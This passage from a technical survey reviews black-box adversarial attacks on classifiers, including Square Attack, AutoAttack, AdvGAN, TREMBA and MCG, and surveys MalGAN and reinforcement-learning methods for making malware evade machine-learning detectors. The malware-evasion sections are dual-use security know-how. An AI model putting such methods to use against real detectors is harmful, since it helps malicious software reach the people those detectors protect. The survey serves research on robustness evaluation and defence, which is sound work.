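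Gradient masking can also happen without any special component. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier so confident that the gradient of its usual training loss came out as exactly zero for almost every pixel value. A gradient attack on that loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while Square Attack lowered it to 47.99%. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the gradient usable again. Random search gets around a masked gradient only if the scores still change, so an attacker who saw only rounded probabilities might have had the same trouble as the gradient attack. A score of 1.0000 can stay at 1.0000 after a change to the image that helped.

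The success of random search also depends on the kind of steps it takes. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several attacks on an MNIST classifier with a masked gradient, using a Euclidean budget of 2.5. A single run of projected gradient descent reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.2%, and 100 runs from different starting points reduced it to 36.0%. Square Attack reduced it to 2.4% in one run. SimBA, also a random search, only reduced it to 75.8%, probably because changing one pixel at a time had too little effect on this classifier.

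When an attacker who sees only scores succeeds where a white-box attacker fails, the defence is probably masking its weaknesses, since the white-box attacker has strictly more information. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls this a strong indication of masking, but it is not a complete test. Researchers often check a defence against a list of five typical symptoms of masking, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case.

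### Square Attack in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein included Square Attack in AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that tests defences and needs no tuning. The other three attacks are white-box. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss, and the third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Square Attack gets a single run of 5,000 queries. The classifier fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds, and its robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly.

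AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 published models without random components. For 13 of them, the drop was more than ten percentage points. Square Attack alone gave a lower figure than reported for 17 models, including all nine trained on MNIST.

Square Attack contributed most to the suite against k-Winners-Take-All, a defence in which each layer passes on only its strongest signals. The defence's original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The best white-box attack in the suite lowered this to 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and all four attacks together to 18.50%.

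Square Attack can also do much worse than gradient attacks. Against another CIFAR-10 defence, it left an accuracy of 71.43%, while one of the gradient attacks reduced it to 0.53%. Nearly every image had an adversarial example, but Square Attack found only a minority of them with 5,000 queries. It also struggled with classifiers whose scores vary at random, because its accept-or-reject step then becomes unreliable. Someone who tested a defence with score-based attacks alone could therefore think it much safer than it is.

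### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. This removes adversarial examples that masking would leave for a search to find.

It is usually unknown how many more images a better attack could fool. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) explain in *RobustBlack* that computing the exact robust accuracy is generally infeasible, and that an attack gives only an upper bound, which a stronger attack might lower. For a few models, a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound. One MNIST classifier in Croce and Hein's test has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% with a budget of 0.3. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 93.97%, so even a perfect search with unlimited queries could have fooled it on at most another 0.65% of the images.

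Such proofs are much harder to get for more complicated images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists a CIFAR-10 model with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, but that model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

For other models, the best available comparison is with white-box attacks. These figures from Croce and Hein are for adversarially trained models and show the accuracy that remains after each attack:

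| Model and budget | No attack | Best white-box attack | Square Attack | All of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.53% | 90.57% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 59.23% | 28.48% | 34.26% | 28.42% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.4% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 27.6% |

Square Attack is slightly ahead on the small black-and-white digits and far behind on the large photographs. This is plausible, since it had 5,000 queries in each case but many more pixels to search in the photographs. It fooled the ImageNet model on about a quarter of the images that the model had classified correctly. It had fooled the ordinary ImageNet classifiers on practically every image, though with a budget about three times as large.

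Djilani and colleagues found the same pattern with 13 other black-box attacks on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. Models that resisted white-box attacks also resisted attacks without access to their parameters. The success rate of LGV, a strong transfer attack, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a defence published in 2020. Attackers can regain a little of this lost success by using robust models as surrogates. Doing so raised the success rate of BASES, which combines several surrogates with feedback from the target, from 1.26% to 12.55% against the most robust models.

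Robust models have improved since Croce and Hein's test, in which the best CIFAR-10 result was 59.53%. In April 2026 the top model on RobustBench correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. An ordinarily trained model scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the top model reached only 42.67% under attack. Progress seems to have slowed, since the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the leaderboard all date from 2018 to 2024.

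Square Attack is one of the four attacks behind these numbers, so it alone cannot have fooled the top model on more than about a fifth of the images. A more persistent attacker might do better. RobustBench lowered the figure for k-Winners-Take-All from 18.50% to 7.40% after 30 more runs of Square Attack and one more gradient attack. The figure for MeanSparse, another entry, fell from 75.28% to 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design.

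Adversarial training also protects a model only against the kind of change used in training. The MNIST classifier that Square Attack reduced to 2.4% had been adversarially trained, but with an ℓ∞ budget. The MNIST model in the table above was trained by the same method with that budget, and it still classified 88.50% of the images correctly after all four attacks. Researchers have to stay within the stated budget for their results to count, but a real attacker can make any change that a person would overlook or tolerate.

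## Generative networks trained as attackers: AdvGAN and MalGAN

SimBA and Square Attack discard what their queries revealed about the target after each image. A generator, a neural network trained to output adversarial examples, keeps some of that information in its parameters. The best-known are AdvGAN, for images, and MalGAN, for malware. Both adapt the generative adversarial network (GAN) from image synthesis.

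### How a GAN trains its generator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* as a way to produce realistic data such as images. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Training pulls the two in opposite directions on a single expression:

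min_G max_D  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image and E is an average over many images. Training the discriminator raises the expression by pushing D towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones. Training the generator lowers it by producing images that D rates as real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Each round has three steps:

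1. Generate a batch of images and take a batch of real ones.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates the two batches better.
3. Generate new images, compute how D would change with each pixel value, and adjust the generator so that its images move in the direction that raises D.

If the networks were flexible enough and the discriminator were fully trained in every round, the generator would end up reproducing the real data and D would return ½ for every image. In practice, the generator can learn very slowly at first. If the discriminator gives an early, poor image a 0.01 probability of being real, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's logit is only −0.01, so the generator barely improves. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest training the generator to maximize log D instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point.

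Step 3 is the difficulty for an attacker. The generator's parameters θ affect the loss L only through the image x that it outputs, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂θ

The second factor depends only on the generator, which the attacker owns. The first is a gradient taken through the network that scores the image. Whoever trains a GAN has both networks and can compute this gradient, but an attacker can't compute it directly for a classifier on somebody else's server, which returns only its outputs.

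An attacker who receives scores could estimate the missing factor as LabSix did, but at 50 queries per estimate, a single pass over 50,000 training images would take 2.5 million queries, and training needs many passes. Attackers usually train a substitute model on the target's answers instead and take the gradient from that.

### Papernot and colleagues' substitute

The substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues came before AdvGAN and MalGAN and has no generator, but both rely on its main idea. In each round, the attacker adds altered copies of the images to the substitute's training set, S_ρ:

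S_(ρ+1) = {x + λ · sign(∇F_y(x)) : x in S_ρ} ∪ S_ρ

F_y is the substitute's score for the label y that the target gave x, and λ was 0.1. If raising a pixel value of 0.50 would raise that score, the pixel is set to 0.60 in the new image. The set doubles each round, so 100 images grow to 6,400 in six rounds.

The 84.24% success rate against MetaMind came from a substitute that started with 150 images from the MNIST test set. To rule out an unfair advantage from using such similar images, Papernot and colleagues also trained a substitute starting with 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. This substitute was only 67.00% accurate, compared with 94.97% for the target, but its adversarial examples still fooled the target 78.72% of the time. The substitute's overall accuracy seems to matter less than whether its score changes in the same directions as the target's.

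The attack takes few queries because it needs no more once the substitute is ready. Papernot and colleagues sent 800 queries to each of the Amazon and Google models and then altered 10,000 digits. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, but they discarded these because they had restricted their attack to labels. Pearce and Landers trained their copy of Proofpoint's spam filter on the filter's scores.

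The success rates overstate how well the attack works. The model hosted by Amazon already misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits, and the perturbation budget was 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. Adversarial training with the same budget cut the success rate to 1.31% in a local test. The success rate was 71.25% when the developer had trained with a budget of only 0.15 and the attacker used 0.4.

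Decision trees were the hardest targets to copy. A neural substitute agreed with a decision tree on 63% of test digits, compared with 78% to 82% for the other kinds of classifier. *Transferability in Machine Learning* recommends neural networks and logistic regression as substitutes, except when the target is a decision tree.

### AdvGAN's generator and its three losses

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) presented AdvGAN in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. Its generator takes an existing image x instead of random numbers and outputs a perturbation G(x), which the attacker adds to the image. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

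L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

The fooling loss, L_adv, measures how far the chosen wrong class t is from having the highest score. Xiao and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's targeted loss, which ZOO also uses. The scores come from the network that supplies the gradients, f, which may be the target or a substitute.

L_GAN is the usual GAN loss, with x + G(x) in place of a generated image. A discriminator is trained to distinguish altered images from originals, which pushes the generator towards changes that look natural.

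L_hinge penalises large changes:

L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c)]

If c is 2.0, the hinge penalty is 0.5 for a perturbation of length 2.5 and zero for one of length 1.8. A plain penalty on length would keep shrinking a change that was already small enough. This probably explains part of the difference in success rates when Xiao and colleagues swapped the losses on MNIST. The attack succeeded on 86.2% of images with the fooling loss and a plain length penalty, and on 91.1% with the hinge penalty instead. Adding the discriminator to the hinge version raised the rate to 98.3%.

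AdvGAN's discriminator judges only realism, so it is less obvious why it should help to fool a classifier. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their examples succeed because they lie closer to real images, but don't test this directly.

They did test whether people notice the changes. They altered 100 photographs to fool Inception-v3 and showed 50 online workers the originals beside the altered versions, each pair for two seconds. The workers judged the altered version more realistic in 49.4% of 500 choices, about what guessing would give. But the perturbation budget was only 0.01, a fifth of what LabSix used on ImageNet, so the changes might have gone unnoticed even without a discriminator. The study included no other attack for comparison.

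### With and without the target's gradients

In the mode that Xiao and colleagues call semi-whitebox, f is the target itself. The attacker needs the target's parameters to train the generator, as in a white-box attack, but needs no access to the target afterwards. For example, an employee could train a generator on a company's classifier and keep using the generator after leaving.

In black-box mode, f is a substitute that imitates the target b. Xiao and colleagues call this distillation, the usual term for training one network to reproduce another's outputs. In the static version, the attacker trains the substitute once, on ordinary images, and then trains the generator against it. The dynamic version alternates between two steps:

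1. Hold the substitute fixed and train the generator and discriminator against it.
2. Hold the generator fixed, send its altered images to the target, and retrain the substitute on the answers together with the target's answers for the original images.

The table gives success rates for targeted attacks, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Target | Semi-whitebox | Black-box, dynamic | Black-box, static |
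|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 97.9% | 93.4% | 30.7% |
| MNIST, model B | 97.1% | 90.1% | 66.6% |
| MNIST, model C | 98.3% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 94.7% | 78.5% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 99.3% | 81.8% | 13.3% |

A substitute trained on ordinary images can agree with the target on all of them and still disagree on altered ones, and a generator trained against the substitute will produce exactly those altered images. The dynamic version corrects the substitute on the images the generator is currently producing. The static version did well only against model C, probably because Xiao and colleagues had given the substitute the same design as that model.

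AdvGAN's black-box attack still depends on transfer, despite Xiao and colleagues' claim that it doesn't. The generator gets its gradient from the substitute, so its examples have to carry over to the target, and the queries only make that more likely. The attack is therefore closer to Papernot and colleagues' method than Xiao and colleagues suggest. The later attacks in the next section use the target's live scores to correct the generator itself.

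It is also unclear whether AdvGAN uses confidence scores, because Xiao and colleagues train the substitute to match the target's "output" without specifying whether that means probabilities or labels. They probably mean probabilities, since distillation normally uses them. They don't give a query count either. If the attacker sent the target one altered version of each of 10,000 images in each of 20 rounds, training would take 200,000 queries.

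Adversarial training made the attack much less effective. Xiao and colleagues trained generators against ordinary models and tested the resulting images on adversarially trained versions, as an attacker unaware of the defence would. Semi-whitebox success fell to between 5.6% and 18.7% on MNIST and between 13.9% and 29.5% on CIFAR-10. AdvGAN still beat two standard white-box attacks in 14 of 15 such comparisons. An attacker who knew about the defence could train against it and might do better.

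### The 92.76% in the MNIST challenge

According to the paper's abstract, AdvGAN also took first place in a public black-box challenge "with 92.76% accuracy". That figure is the accuracy the defended model kept, not the attack's success rate.

The rules are in *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The organisers adversarially trained a network on MNIST, kept its parameters secret, and invited researchers to alter the 10,000 test digits so that its accuracy on them would be low. No pixel could change by more than 0.3. The network classified 92.76% of AdvGAN's digits correctly. It misclassified the other 7.24%, including some digits it would have got wrong without the attack. The runner-up, which had attacked three adversarially trained copies of the network, left its accuracy at 93.54%, so AdvGAN took first place by 78 digits.

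The contest also tested transfer. Entrants had the secret network's design and training code, so they could train their own copies. They could not query the secret network freely, though the organisers returned its predictions for each submission. The result therefore provides little evidence about AdvGAN's alternating black-box mode, which depends on querying the target repeatedly.

AdvGAN reduced accuracy to 88.93% with full access to a published robust network from the same group. Square Attack, which uses only scores, reduced accuracy to 88.25% on the contest's second leaderboard, after the organisers released the secret parameters. The two networks may not be identical, so the small gap means little, but access to gradients does not seem to have given AdvGAN an advantage on these digits.

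### MalGAN

A year before AdvGAN, Hu and Tan (2017) attacked malware detectors in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*. The detectors classify a program from its feature vector, a list of 160 ones and zeros that each record whether the program calls a particular system function. Their method, MalGAN, alters this list.

The generator takes a malware vector m and ten random numbers. The random numbers allow it to produce several versions of the same vector. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and values above 0.5 become ones. The final vector has a one wherever the original or the generator's output has one. If the original is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the generator outputs (0.3, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1), the result is (1, 1, 0, 1). MalGAN only adds features because removing a function that a program needs might break it.

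Rounding to ones and zeros leaves no usable gradient, so during training the substitute detector receives, for each feature, the larger of the original value and the generator's unrounded output, here (1, 0.8, 0.2, 1). The generator minimises the logarithm of the malware probability that the substitute assigns to this vector. After each batch, the real detector labels the rounded vectors and some harmless programs, and the substitute trains on those labels.

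MalGAN is a label-only attack because the real detector returns only "malware" or "benign". The generator lowers a confidence score, but that score comes from the substitute detector. The design would work equally well with scores from the real detector.

Hu and Tan trained six kinds of detector on data from 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware. The table gives the share of malware detected in the test set. The attacker and the detector were trained on the same programs in the third column and on different programs in the last column.

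| Detector | Original malware | Altered, same training data | Altered, different training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95% | 0.19% | 0.80% |
| Decision tree | 92–94% | 0.16% | 2.11% |
| Logistic regression | 92% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Support vector machine | 93% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Neural network | 94–95% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Vote of all five | 94–96% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

MalGAN did well even against decision trees, which Papernot and colleagues' substitutes had copied badly. This may be partly because 160 yes-or-no features are simpler than an image. MalGAN's substitute also only has to be right about the vectors the generator is currently producing.

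A comparison in the same paper supports that second explanation. Hu and Tan trained a substitute for the random forest, kept it fixed, and added features one at a time by following its gradient. The forest still detected 90.96% of the altered test vectors. When they retrained the substitute on altered vectors as they went, detection fell to 46.18% on the training programs but stayed at 90.12% on new ones. AdvGAN's static and dynamic results differ for much the same reason, but here retraining without a generator barely reduced detection of new programs.

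Hu and Tan then retrained the random forest on MalGAN's output. It detected 100% of the altered vectors until they retrained MalGAN against it, after which it detected none. Retraining MalGAN took at most one pass through its training data. Hu and Tan repeated the process ten times, with the same result each time. They conclude that detectors based on machine learning can hardly work under such conditions.

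That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) object that the attacker has to know the detector's complete set of features, because both the substitute and the generator work on them. Hu and Tan had already argued that an attacker could infer the features from the detector's responses to test files. This may be feasible for one known type of feature, but much harder for a detector that combines thousands of measurements of different kinds.

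Hu and Tan also stopped at the feature vector, a list of ones and zeros, and did not check whether working malware could have those features. Anderson and colleagues call the step from vector to valid file essential and note that researchers had not yet studied it in the general case. The problem hardly arises with images, because any set of pixel values is an image.

*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) also objects that MalGAN uses the detector in its training, which is inconvenient for a real attacker. Kawai and colleagues tried to make the method more realistic with a version that trains on a single malware sample. According to *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023), their version also gives the generator and the detector different lists of functions, whereas the original gave both the same list.

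### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning is another way to train an attacker without the target's gradient. An agent, the program being trained, observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. It learns to estimate how much future reward each action is likely to bring, and it chooses actions with higher estimates more often. Training compares these estimates with the rewards the agent receives, so it needs the gradient of the agent's own network but not the target's.

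Anderson and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to real Windows files, which avoided having to turn a vector back into a program. The state was a numerical summary of the file, and each action was one of a fixed set of changes meant to preserve the program's behaviour. The agent received a reward of 10 if the detector labelled the changed file benign and 0 otherwise. It could make up to ten changes per file and 50,000 in training. The target was a set of decision trees, so it had no gradient that even an attacker with full access could use.

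They trained four agents on different collections of malware and tested each on 200 files it had not encountered, counting only files the detector had originally caught. For comparison, they also chose changes at random.

| Collection | Evasion with trained agent | Evasion with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed malware | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut, a virus family | 10% | 9% |
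| BrowseFox, adware | 19% | 18% |

With at most 200 files per test, differences of one to three percentage points could easily be due to chance. The agents tended to need fewer changes when they succeeded. But the conditions favoured them, since the agent's summary of each file used the same features as the detector, and Anderson and colleagues expected worse results in practice. Random changes also reduced the number of commercial antivirus engines that flagged a file about as much as the agents' choices did.

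Even these figures are too high, because two of the ten evasive files that Anderson and colleagues ran no longer worked. Retraining the detector on evasive ransomware cut the agent's success rate from 12% to 8%, but they warn that the detector may have partly learned to recognise traces of their editing software.

The results were probably poor partly because the agent learned little from each attempt. During training, between 1.2% and 4.9% of the changes produced an evasive file. Every other change earned a reward of zero, whether it had nearly worked or had made the file easier to detect. A confidence score would have distinguished these cases. Anderson and colleagues cite an evolutionary attack on PDF malware detectors that used scores and evaded both of its targets on every file. Another attack on PDF detectors had only labels, but it constructed a score by counting how many changes it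 took to flip the label, much as LabSix constructed one from noisy copies. It also succeeded on every file. Both attacks could check each altered file's behaviour, which Anderson and colleagues' agent could not, so the lack of a score is probably not the whole explanation.

### Training once or searching each time

Xiao and colleagues report that a trained AdvGAN produces 1,000 adversarial examples in under a hundredth of a second, while an optimisation attack takes more than three hours. This comparison excludes the time to train the generator. Against a remote target, the number of queries matters more than computing time.

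Hu and Tan give no query count for MalGAN, but their set-up allows an estimate. About 32,000 malware samples remained for training after they set aside test and validation data. The generator changes its output in every pass, so each pass needs about 32,000 new labels. The random forest's detection rate fell to roughly zero near the 40th pass, after about 1.3 million queries, not counting those for harmless programs and progress checks.

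| Trained attacker | Queries for training | Queries per new input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, Amazon | 800 | 0 | 96.19% misclassified |
| Papernot and colleagues, MetaMind, hand-drawn start | 6,400 | 0 | 78.72% misclassified |
| AdvGAN, dynamic | not reported | 0 | 78.5–94.0% hit the chosen class |
| MalGAN, random forest | about 1.3 million | 0 | 99.8% of vectors undetected |
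| Anderson and colleagues | 50,000 | up to 10 | 10–24% evaded |

If a search averaged 100 queries per input, the substitute for Amazon's model would start saving queries after eight images and MalGAN after 13,000 vectors. MalGAN's 1.3 million queries may cost nothing if the detector is a product that runs on the attacker's own computer, as Hu and Tan assume. Sending that many to a paid service at a dollar per thousand would cost $1,300, and the provider might notice.

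AdvGAN's generator receives the image but not the target class, so under the formula as written, an attacker may have to train a separate generator for each class they want the model to wrongly predict. With a search-based attack, the attacker only has to change the loss to switch targets.

A trained generator also becomes less useful whenever the target changes, whereas a search stores nothing that could go out of date. When Hu and Tan retrained their random forest, it caught every vector from the old generator, and MalGAN had to query the forest again to evade detection.

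AdvGAN's dynamic version failed on about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, and running the same generator on them again would give the same result. A search can use more queries on the difficult images, so an attacker who can query the target would do better to try the generator first and search only where it fails.

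## Generators guided by score queries, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019 several groups have built attacks that combine a trained generator with a search. They train the generator on substitute models, without querying the target, and then use the target's scores to correct the generator's output for each image.

### TREMBA: searching a short code

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, call their attack TREMBA. It has two networks. The encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, the code z, and the decoder D turns a code into a perturbation:

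δ = ε · tanh(D(z))

The tanh function only returns values between −1 and 1, so every code produces a change within the perturbation budget.

Huang and Zhang train both networks together against a substitute. For untargeted attacks, the training loss is the margin loss on the substitute's logits, with a lower limit of −κ. ZOO mostly set κ to zero, so its loss stopped falling once an image crossed the decision boundary. TREMBA sets κ to 200 because images pushed further into a wrong class are more likely to fool other models too. Training therefore keeps pushing images long after they have fooled the substitute.

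The attack on the target then changes only the code:

1. Encode the image, decode the result into a perturbation and query the target with the altered image. Stop if the attack succeeds.
2. Make 20 slightly noisy copies of the code, decode each one and query the target with the 20 altered images.
3. Estimate from the 20 losses how the loss changes with each number in the code.
4. Move the code in the direction that lowers the loss and go back to step 2.

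Step 3 is an NES estimate, made for the code instead of the pixels:

g = (1/b) Σ_k L(x + ε · tanh(D(z + σu_k))) · u_k / σ

Here b is the number of copies, u_k is the random noise for copy k, and L is the loss computed from the target's scores.

An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, while TREMBA's code for it contains 1,568, or 96 times fewer. For the same number of random directions, the cosine similarity between an NES estimate and the true gradient is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of dimensions, so it is almost ten times higher for the code than for the pixels.

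A small search space does not by itself make an attack effective. AutoZOOM, an earlier attack, can also search a compressed code, but its decoder is trained only to reproduce pictures. When Huang and Zhang shrank AutoZOOM's code to 512 numbers, its success rate in untargeted attacks on the classifier VGG-19 fell from 94.18% to 64.35%. TREMBA's decoder is trained to produce patterns that tend to mislead classifiers. When trained to make classifiers label photographs as a tench, a kind of fish, it produced perturbations with patterns that resemble fish scales.

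Huang and Zhang trained the ImageNet generator using 49,000 photographs and four substitute classifiers, then tested it on other photographs and four other classifiers. The table gives the success rate and average number of queries for attacks with the target class "tench", a perturbation budget of 0.03125 and a limit of 50,000 queries. "Transfer + NES" starts NES from an adversarial example made on the same substitutes.

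| Target | AutoZOOM | NES | Transfer + NES | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 25.80%; 40,195 | 94.86%; 12,283 | 96.26%; 6,854 | 98.47%; 853 |
| ResNet-34 | 26.25%; 39,681 | 93.89%; 14,418 | 95.97%; 8,737 | 96.38%; 1,206 |
| DenseNet-121 | 31.98%; 37,628 | 95.65%; 12,538 | 96.59%; 8,627 | 98.50%; 1,124 |
| MobileNetV2 | 27.03%; 39,689 | 97.76%; 10,276 | 98.04%; 9,375 | 99.16%; 1,210 |

Huang and Zhang counted any shortfall from the best success rate as attacks that used all 50,000 queries, so failures do not artificially lower these averages.

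TREMBA needed seven to eight times fewer queries than NES with a transferred start, although both used the same substitutes. Its advantage therefore comes from more than a good starting point. Two of the substitutes, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, were smaller relatives of two targets, but TREMBA did about as well against the other two targets.

TREMBA shares one drawback with earlier generators, since targeted attacks need a separate one for each chosen class.

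Huang and Zhang also tried untargeted attacks on Google Cloud Vision, with a budget of 0.05 and at most 500 queries. TREMBA succeeded on nine of ten images with an average of 8 queries, and NES succeeded on seven with an average of 245. Ten images are too few to compare the success rates, but the difference in queries is large. The test was lenient because any new top label counted as a success, even one that still described the picture reasonably well.

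### MCG: learning from earlier attacks

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, start from the idea that an attacker who has altered many images should need fewer queries for the next one. Their meta conditional generator (MCG) treats each image as a task and uses meta-learning, which prepares a model to adapt to a new task with a few more training steps.

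MCG's generator takes an image and some random numbers and outputs a perturbation, so it can propose many different changes to the same picture. Yin and colleagues first trained it to imitate perturbations that a white-box attack had produced on a substitute. Then they meta-trained it on batches of 16 images:

1. Make a copy of the generator for each image.
2. Train each copy for four steps to fool the substitute on its own image.
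3. Move the shared generator slightly towards the average of the copies.

If φ stands for the shared parameters and φ_i for those of copy i, step 3 is

φ ← φ + β · (1/n) Σ_i (φ_i − φ)

If a parameter starts at 0.50 and two copies finish at 0.60 and 0.48, the average shift is 0.04. With a β of 0.5, the parameter moves half that far, to 0.52. Yin and colleagues used a much smaller β, 0.0006. Over many batches, the shared generator's parameters settle at values from which a few steps in any of several directions make it effective on a particular image.

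An attack on a new image and an unfamiliar target goes as follows:

1. Retrain the last three layers of the substitute to match the scores that the target returned for earlier images, their altered versions and the new image.
2. Train a copy of the generator for a few steps on the new image, using the updated substitute.
3. Generate a perturbation and use it as the starting point for an ordinary score-based attack, such as Square Attack.
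4. Save the target's answers for the next image.

The first two steps adapt the generator to the target and the image. In step 3, MCG searches the pixels as usual, so the search is not limited to what the generator can produce.

Yin and colleagues tested MCG on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 as the substitute, a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the average and median number of queries. All success rates were at least 99%.

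| Target | Untargeted: Square alone | Untargeted: MCG + Square | Targeted: Square alone | Targeted: MCG + Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73; 26 | 32; 1 | 1,098; 819 | 798; 519 |
| VGG-16 | 83; 28 | 25; 1 | 1,113; 819 | 784; 529 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 136; 68 | 60; 1 | 1,679; 1,242 | 1,149; 661 |
| Inception-v3 | 211; 64 | 124; 24 | 1,789; 1,120 | 1,455; 868 |

A median of 1 means that the generator's first proposal fooled the target on at least half the images, before any score had guided the search. Yin and colleagues' results for partial versions of MCG show where those first-try successes came from:

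| Version of the generator | First-try success, ResNet-18 | First-try success, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates white-box perturbations | 35.2% | 46.1% |
| Meta-trained | 56.8% | 70.0% |
| Meta-trained and adapted to the image | 57.9% | 70.4% |
| As above, with the substitute retrained on the target's scores | 60.1% | 71.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from meta-training, which doesn't use the target. Adapting the generator to the image and the target added about three percentage points on one classifier and about one point on the other. In these tests, the target's scores helped mainly in the Square Attack that followed.

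The conditions also suited MCG. Yin and colleagues meta-trained the generator on training photographs from the same ten classes as the test photographs, and the substitute and target models were all trained on ImageNet.

### When the substitutes mislead

A poor substitute model hurts TREMBA more than MCG, because TREMBA can only try the small set of perturbations that its decoder produces, and few of these may affect the target. If MCG provides a bad starting point, Square Attack can overwrite it patch by patch.

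Yin and colleagues retrained TREMBA with ResNet-50 as its only substitute and ran targeted attacks with at most 10,000 queries. TREMBA succeeded on 91.1% of the images against VGG-16 but on only 13.3% against Inception-v3. Against Inception-v3, NES, which uses no prior knowledge, succeeded on 63.3%, and Square Attack on 99.0%. TREMBA's few successes there took an average of 9,462 queries, so a higher limit might have helped. It also had one substitute instead of the four in its own paper, and Yin and colleagues had a competing attack. Even so, the result shows that an attack with wrong prior knowledge can do much worse than one with none.

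MCG loses much of its advantage when the substitute and the target have learned different classes. Yin and colleagues trained the substitute on five ImageNet classes and the target on five others. MCG then cut Square Attack's average queries by 10% to 24%, compared with 41% to 70% in the first test. It slightly increased SignHunter's average against ResNet-18.

Adversarial training causes a similar mismatch. Against two adversarially trained classifiers, MCG left Square Attack's success rates unchanged and reduced its queries by only 8% and 17%. TREMBA's success rates against such models were about 10 percentage points higher than those of competing attacks, but Huang and Zhang had used substitutes that were also adversarially trained. To do the same, an attacker would have to know about the defence and have a similarly defended model.

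In a more realistic test, the researchers used MCG against Imagga's commercial tagging service, which recognises more than 3,000 kinds of everyday object and learned from data unknown to them. They tried to remove the top three labels from each of 100 photographs, with at most 500 queries per photograph. MCG raised Square Attack's success rate from 49% to 69% and SignHunter's from 51% to 82%. The substitute evidently had enough in common with Imagga's model to be useful, perhaps because the photographs came from ImageNet.

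### What BlackboxBench found

Papers that propose an attack use their own targets, budgets and competitors, so their figures are hard to compare. For BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues ran published attacks under shared conditions. They tested every attack they could in four settings: targeted and untargeted, each with an ℓ∞ or a Euclidean limit. The test images were the 10,000 in CIFAR-10's test set and, for attacks that use queries, 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. They recorded the success rate and the average and median number of queries. When they randomly redrew the ImageNet sample five times, the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

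The benchmark contains 14,950 evaluations, each of one attack against one target, on one dataset and in one setting. Of these, 13,332 are for transfer attacks and 630 are for label-only attacks. The comparison of score-based attacks uses the remaining 988, which cover 16 methods.

MCG came first among the 16 in both targeted and untargeted attacks. PRGF, which uses a substitute's gradient to choose better directions for gradient estimation, came close behind without a trained generator. This suggests that much of MCG's lead over Square Attack comes from having a substitute at all. Zheng and colleagues report that the best success rate at a perturbation budget of 1/255 was 31%, which both MCG and Square Attack reached. A substitute may therefore save queries without finding many adversarial examples that a longer search would miss.

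Baoyuan Wu is a corresponding author of both the benchmark paper and the MCG paper, so the benchmark is not an independent test of MCG, though the code is public and others can rerun it. The benchmark also leaves out TREMBA, so it doesn't show whether MCG or TREMBA is the better generator.

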